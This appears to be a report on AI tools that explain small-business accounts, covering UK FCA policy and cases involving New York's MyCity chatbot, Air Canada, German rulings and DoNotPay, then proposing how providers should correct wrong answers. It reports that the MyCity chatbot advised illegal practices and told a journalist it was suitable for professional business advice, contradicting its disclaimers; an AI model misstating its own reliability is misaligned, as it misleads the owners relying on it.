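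The proposed review would cover individuals' savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt management. It doesn't mention business accounts. It might cover a sole trader's debts, but probably not a company owner's questions about cash flow, even though Mills hopes that AI will help small businesses make good financial decisions too.

Mills also proposed a free AI service to give consumers impartial financial information and guidance, so that good help doesn't depend on being able to pay for the best models. It could cover debt, pensions, savings, fraud and how to complain. The Money and Pensions Service, a public body, might run it, with the FCA bringing the partners together. The plan doesn't include reading business accounts, but the idea would suit that task because a public service would have no bookkeeping subscription to sell and would earn no referral fee from a lender.

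### What the FCA has done since

In June 2026, before the Mills Review came out, the FCA promised to publish examples of good and poor practice in using AI. It also ruled out new regulations for AI, as FOW (2026) reported. The FCA published the examples in *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October and updated the publication on 1 December. The examples come from the FCA's supervision of firms, its contact with industry and its testing programmes.

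EconoTimes reports that the examples introduce no new requirements. They cover testing results across customer groups, assigning responsibility and preparing for disruption. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, also describes the publication as help with applying existing rules. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) highlights the risk of firms depending too heavily on their AI suppliers, which is a different problem from an owner acting on a wrong answer.

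Regulated firms remain responsible for AI they buy from others, so if a bank put an explanation tool in its app, the FCA could ask how the bank tests it. The FCA might not ask this of a bookkeeping company that gave customers the same explanation.

On the day of the publication, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave a speech titled *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). According to EconoTimes, Rusu said the FCA was building six of the seven Mills recommendations into its current work. It isn't clear which one it left out, and the FCA doesn't appear to have announced the start of the perimeter review. Of the seven, the perimeter review and the free AI service matter most to small business owners, so the omission could make a real difference to them.

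Rusu also asked companies that offer general-purpose AI for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information and advice, but set no deadline. *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) describes this as a call for AI companies to do more to protect consumers.

A disclaimer could at least correct the common misunderstanding that AI-generated financial information is regulated. In an FCA survey of 666 UK adults aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them, 44% of the younger respondents believed this. In the survey for the Mills Review, only 40% recognised that someone who got investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool would have no formal route to redress. Both surveys covered consumers, but small business owners may be just as unsure.

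Every unregulated answer could carry the same disclaimer, such as "No financial regulator covers this answer, and you can't take a complaint about it to the ombudsman." This would tell owners what happens if the answer is wrong, but it wouldn't help them find the mistake.

In late November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for AI that acts on a customer's behalf. It addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. These expectations could matter to bookkeeping companies if their assistants start applying for loans or moving money, but a tool that only explains accounts doesn't act on a customer's behalf.

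### Whether the rules should go further

Investment firms have argued for equal treatment. International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review* quotes Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers and advisers, who wants a changed perimeter to keep "a level playing field for regulated firms". The law firm TLT also warns that regulated firms could face obligations that AI platforms don't. Investment firms would benefit if their competitors faced higher costs, but that doesn't make their argument wrong. The Ontario experiment found that bad advice swayed people whether it came from a person or an AI, so there seems little reason to require only one of them to check that its advice is suitable.

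A better reason to extend the rules is that owners can't detect errors. Betterment's clients couldn't leave over a fault they couldn't see, and an explanation tool could likewise keep its customers for years while giving some of them false profit figures. Regular testing and a duty to report errors would deal with this directly.

The case against extending the rules is that expensive compliance could take away the only help many owners can afford. If licensing, testing and insurance cost $2 million a year, that would be $2 per user for a company with a million users and $200 per user for one with 10,000. Small companies might leave the market, and large ones might make their assistants refuse any question about hiring or borrowing. Owners could then turn to general chatbots that can't see their books, and a rule that covered bookkeeping assistants but exempted general chatbots would encourage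 them to do so.

There is also little direct evidence of harm to small firms. TheCityUK, a financial industry body, reported that some of its members said even clarifications of existing rules should respond to clearly defined problems backed by evidence. This standard is sensible for familiar risks but works less well when the people harmed can't tell that anything went wrong. Someone has to look for the evidence, which is a good reason to include business accounts in the perimeter review before deciding on new rules.

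The balance depends on the stakes and on how many owners would stop using the tools. Suppose new rules cut the share of wrong answers from 10% to 5%, a right answer is worth $200 to the owner, and owners who stop using the tool get no benefit or harm from it:

| Loss from a wrong answer | Average value of an answer without the rules | Average value with the rules | The rules help overall if |
|---|---|---|---|
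| $200 | $160 | $180 | Fewer than 11% of owners stop |
| $1,000 | $80 | $140 | Fewer than 43% stop |
| $3,000 | −$120 | $40 | Any owners keep using it |

The figures are invented, but they suggest that the same rules should not apply to every answer. Strict rules are easier to justify when a tool recommends borrowing or hiring than when it explains what a balance sheet is.

The UK already has a legal mechanism for lighter rules, the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury regulate a specific activity without requiring full authorisation. Mills lists it among the options for AI. The Treasury might, for example, require companies whose tools advise small firms on borrowing or hiring to test those tools on books with planted errors, suspend faulty answers and warn the owners who received them. A company could do this without a licensed adviser for every customer. It would still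 need to publish its test results so that owners could tell whether it follows the rules.

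## How wrong answers were handled at MyCity, Air Canada and DoNotPay

Even a carefully tested AI tool will give some people wrong answers, and its provider then has to decide what to do about them. New York City, Air Canada and DoNotPay, a legal software company, all had to do this in public. None of their chatbots explained financial statements, but New York's was built for business owners and DoNotPay sold a plan for small businesses. The Air Canada case concerned a traveller.

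### New York's chatbot for business owners

In October 2023, New York City added a chatbot to MyCity, its website for public services. New York City (2023) promised business owners "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages" on topics including how to avoid fines.

Five months later, in March 2024, reporters at The Markup, a US news site that investigates technology, found that the MyCity chatbot was advising owners to break the law. Their investigation, republished as *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot* (2026), lists answers such as that employers could take workers' tips, restaurants could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. All three are generally illegal in the city.

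The chatbot also gave inconsistent answers to the same question. It once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten Markup staff members asked, all ten got the wrong answer. If it was right about one time in 11, an owner who asked twice would have received the same wrong answer twice 83% of the time. Asking again can reveal that a tool is unreliable if it is right half the time, but here it would have made most owners more confident in the wrong answer.

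A small note on the page already warned that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". Another sentence suggested checking answers against the links it provided, though it often provided none. After the investigation, the city made several changes:

| Change | What it asked of owners | What it told past users |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger disclaimers, spring 2024 | Double-check every answer, and don't treat it as legal or professional advice | Only a general warning, if they came back |
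| Fewer questions accepted | Look elsewhere for the rest | Nothing |
| Compulsory acceptance of the chatbot's limits | Agree before asking | Only a general warning, if they came back |
| Removal, February 2026 | Use the city's main website | That the "beta test has ended" |

The stronger disclaimers conflicted with the chatbot's purpose. The city had launched it to answer questions about what the law allows, and an owner who asks such a question wants legal advice in the ordinary sense. The chatbot also contradicted the disclaimers. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* reports that it answered yes when a journalist asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice. A company that adds a disclaimer should at least test whether the tool's answers contradict it.

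Limiting the questions the MyCity chatbot accepted was better than asking owners to catch its mistakes, because it prevented some wrong answers. The city also improved some of the answers, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). But neither change helped an employer who had already started taking workers' tips.

The MyCity chatbot stayed online for 22 months after the investigation. The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and cut it to save money. The closing notice made the shutdown sound like the planned end of a trial, which would not prompt anyone to recheck an old answer.

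The Markup's coverage doesn't mention any message to people who had received wrong answers, and the city may not have been able to send one. The city kept some questions for review but otherwise deleted chat data within 30 days, so most records from the first four months were presumably gone by the time the reporters published. It could still have posted corrections on the chatbot's page without any user data, such as "This chatbot told some employers that they could take workers' tips. They can't." Trade groups could have shared the corrections too. The head of one, the NYC Hospitality Alliance, had already heard about the errors from a business owner.

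### What Air Canada had to pay

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot's answer, customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But the airline didn't accept applications after the trip. The answer included a link to the page with the correct rule, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

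Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund within a week. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused to refund Moffatt, who had reported the error. It offered a C$200 coupon instead, which Moffatt did not accept.

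Moffatt took the claim to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it appears on an ordinary page or in a chatbot's answer.

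The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

Air Canada's third defence relied on its contract terms, but the airline didn't supply the relevant part of the contract. The decision therefore doesn't settle whether a properly documented disclaimer would have protected Air Canada, which is the most important question for bookkeeping software.

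The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly made an inaccurate or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The owner of the shop with the misbooked loan would struggle to show at least two of these elements, carelessness and reasonable reliance. The tool repeated a figure from the owner's own books, so its provider may not have been careless, and the terms of service tell owners not to rely on the tool's answers. The owner would have a better case if the software itself had put the loan under sales.

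Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, for a total of C$812.02. The damages appear to be C$20 too low. The two tickets cost C$794.98 and C$845.38, a total of C$1,640.36, but Rivers put it at C$1,630.36. He also overstated the total reduced fare for the first flight by C$10. He had tried to correct Moffatt's calculation, which used the right total for the tickets. A fixed arithmetic check would have caught both mistakes.

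The sum was small and, as Business Law Today notes, this was not a court decision. Other judges don't have to follow it.

### Later rulings in Germany

In May 2026, Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm also held a company responsible for its chatbot's answers. The chatbot, run by a cosmetic treatment company, had wrongly described the company's two managing doctors as specialists. The company argued that the AI worked largely by itself. According to the law firm Härting (2026), the court found that the company could give the chatbot instructions and filter its output by keyword, so the answers counted as the company's own conduct. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the ruling as consistent with the Canadian decision. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final, and the court allowed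 an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

A Munich court addressed more directly the argument that users can check for themselves. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to subscription scams. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026) rejected this argument because speakers remain responsible for a statement even if further research could disprove it. The judges compared the summary to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. They added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link.

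Checking might not have settled the matter anyway, because the article Google cited didn't mention the publishers. A careful reader would also have had to doubt many correct answers. In an analysis by the AI company Oumi, reported in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the linked sources failed to support 56% of the AI Overviews' correct answers.

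The publishers also had trouble reporting the error. They complained by letter and email on 2 February 2026, but Google replied that it couldn't process the complaint at that email address and sent them to an online form. A search eight days later still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The text had disappeared by the time of the hearing, but the court still issued an injunction, partly because nothing stopped the AI from generating the same claims again. An explanation tool could also repeat a wrong answer about the shop's profit if it replaced the answer but left the loan under sales.

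The Munich judges noted that the summary contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so a company with a prominent warning could argue that its case is different. Within days of the Munich ruling, a Berlin court found for Google in a trademark case about AI summaries that mentioned cheaper versions of branded perfumes (SKW Schwarz, *KI Flash*, 2026). The court didn't treat the summaries as Google's own advertising, because they stayed close to the search results and linked every statement to one. An AI explanation of a shop's profit is closer to the Munich case, because the tool selects the figures and draws its own conclusion from them.

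All three German cases were about stopping the statements. None involved a user seeking compensation after acting on a wrong answer, so the Canadian decision is still the closest guide for an owner who has lost money.

### DoNotPay's notice to past subscribers

DoNotPay sold what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". Its small business plan cost $49.99 a month at times. The company claimed the service could check a firm's website for hundreds of legal violations using only an email address. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the service could not do this.

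In its *Complaint*, the FTC also alleged that DoNotPay's staff had not tested the quality and accuracy of most of its legal features and that the company had hired no lawyers to do so. A subscriber who wanted to sue someone for assault only had to describe the incident in a "short phrase", from which the software produced a half-page demand letter. Most subscribers would have found it hard to judge the quality of such a letter.

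DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The final *Decision and Order*, issued in January 2025, required it to pay $193,000, about what 320 firms would have paid for a year of the small business plan. The company may not claim that its service performs like a professional unless it has reliable evidence, such as objective tests by qualified people. The order's list of professional services includes accounting and bookkeeping.

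The order binds only DoNotPay, but the law behind it applies to other companies. A company would be wise to have test results before it tells US owners that its AI explains accounts "like an accountant".

DoNotPay also had 180 days to email every new subscriber from 2021 to 2023 whose address it still had. A year after the order, it had to report to the FTC on these notices under penalty of perjury. DoNotPay was the only one of the three providers required to contact past users.

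The required notice is mostly about advertising, although the FTC's case page describes it as a warning about the limits of the legal features. It tells customers that the FTC considers some of DoNotPay's claims false and that the company has agreed to stop making them. It doesn't suggest rechecking any contract or letter, so an owner who had used a faulty employment contract since 2022 could read the email and keep using it. A customer who joined in January 2021 might not receive the email until four and a half years later.

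### The case for disclaimers

New York officials argued that the chatbot did more good than harm. A spokesperson said it had already given thousands of people accurate answers, and told Engadget that the site labelled it as a pilot, disclosed the risks and encouraged users to double-check its answers.

Part of this defence is reasonable. If companies had to pay for every wrong answer, they could withdraw the only help many owners can afford, as they could under strict regulation. A clear warning lets owners judge whether a cheap answer that may be wrong is good enough for the decision they face.

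A disclaimer makes every owner check the same answer separately. The rule on tips is the same for every employer in New York. If 1,000 owners asked about it and each paid a lawyer $300 to check the answer, they would spend $300,000 in total, while the city could have had a lawyer check it once for $300. A formula in bookkeeping software can likewise be checked once for everyone who uses it.

The shop's loan is different because the owner probably knows whether the $40,000 has to be repaid, while the software company may not be able to find out at a reasonable cost. A tool should therefore ask the owner for facts only the owner knows, and its maker should check the rules and the arithmetic. Telling the owner to "check important information" leaves both tasks to the owner.

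Disclaimers also do nothing for people who have already acted. For them, the provider needs a way to correct the answer.

### Correcting the shop's profit figure

Bookkeepers already have a method for correcting the books, but an explanation tool must also correct what it told the owner. Suppose the shop's owner asked the tool several questions in January, sent last year's accounts to a lender in February and came across the loan agreement in May. A full correction would take five steps:

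1. Look up the saved answers. For each one, the tool should have kept the question, the wording of the answer, the date, the software version and the ledger entries it used.
2. Find every answer that used the $40,000 entry, including those that didn't mention it.
3. Tell the owner which answers were wrong and which decisions they might have affected.
4. Add a correcting entry to the books, leaving the original visible.
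5. Help the owner notify the lender and anyone else who relied on the figures.

New York would have failed at the first step because it deleted most chats within 30 days. Keeping every conversation in a central database creates a privacy risk, so a bookkeeping company could store each answer in the business owner's account alongside the ledger. Owners already have to keep their accounting records for several years.

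The second step would turn up these answers:

| Question in January | First answer | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did I make a profit last year? | $40,000 | $0 |
| What is my debt service coverage ratio? | 1.25 | 0 |
| How much cash will I have in three months? | $7,000 to $13,000 | $3,000 short to $3,000 in hand |
| How many more items must I sell if I cut prices by 10%? | 31% more | 36% more |
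| How much is in the bank? | $8,000 | $8,000 |

A search for "$40,000 profit" would find only the first row. The answer about price cuts depends on the profit margin, which the loan also distorted, so the tool has to find affected answers by the ledger entries they relied on instead of by their wording. The bank balance was correct, so including it in the notice would only confuse the owner.

If the software had categorised the loan itself, the company would also need to search other customers' books for deposits the software had handled the same way, so that one owner's discovery could help many others.

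The notice to the owner should be much more specific than DoNotPay's email:

> On 12 January, we told you that your business made a profit of $40,000 last year. That was wrong. Your books counted a $40,000 loan as sales, and without it the business made no profit. Our answer about hiring an assistant used the same figure, so if you have hired someone or plan to, we suggest looking at that decision again. Three other answers have changed too, and we have listed them below.

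To correct the mistake, the bookkeeper adds an entry that reduces sales by $40,000 and increases the loans the shop owes by $40,000. Cash doesn't change. Deleting the original entry would give the same totals, but nobody could see why the tool reported a profit in January or what the owner believed when deciding to hire. An "edit" button can cause the same problem if the software doesn't keep the earlier version.

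The date of the entry also matters, because by May the shop has closed last year's books. If the bookkeeper reduces this year's sales by $40,000 and trade stays the same, the shop will seem to have sold $440,000 of goods and lost $40,000, when it actually sold $480,000 and broke even. The bookkeeper should instead correct last year's figures, or reduce this year's opening equity by $40,000 and add the loan to the opening balances. The explanation tool should then use the corrected figures whenever it compares the two years.

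An owner who has already filed a tax return may need to amend it. At a 20% tax rate, the shop would have paid $8,000 on a profit it never made, which is as much as it had in the bank at the end of the year.

The hardest part is dealing with the lender, which received accounts that implied a coverage ratio of 1.25 and may have lent money because of them. The tool can list which reports the owner exported and draft a short letter with both sets of figures, but the owner should send it. The accounts belong to the owner, and if the tool wrote to lenders by itself, owners would have a strong reason never to correct their books.

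The owner has some reason to stay silent, because the lender might be able to demand early repayment if the accounts were wrong, depending on the loan agreement. But an owner who keeps borrowing on figures they know are false could be accused of deception, which is far worse than admitting a bookkeeping mistake. This is a good time to pay for an accountant or a lawyer.

### Who pays for the mistake

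Correcting a wrong answer doesn't recover the wages the shop has already paid an employee it can't afford. The terms for QuickBooks and Xero limit most claims to about a year's fees and don't guarantee compensation for a wrong AI answer.

Guarantees do exist for tax software. Intuit has long promised to pay the penalty and interest if a calculation error in TurboTax, its US tax preparation software, causes them. This promise is relatively easy to administer because a tax authority states the correct amount and the size of the penalty. It would not cover the shop, because the software calculated correctly from a wrong entry.

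A guarantee on explanations would therefore have to specify whose errors it covered. It might cover mistakes in the tool's calculations and in entries the software made by itself, but not mistakes in entries the owner made. It would also have to be limited to certain questions. Suppose 1% of answers are wrong because of the tool and each wrong answer costs the owner $3,000. Guaranteeing 100 answers a year would cost the company $3,000 per owner on average, far more than a subscription. Guaranteeing two, such as answers about hiring and borrowing, would cost $60.

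If only one owner in ten notices the error and claims, the cost falls to $6 per owner, and the company saves $54 per owner by not telling the other nine. A guarantee that pays only those who complain could discourage the company from looking for its own mistakes. To avoid this, the company would have to promise to pay for errors it finds without waiting for a claim, and let an outside auditor check that it is looking.
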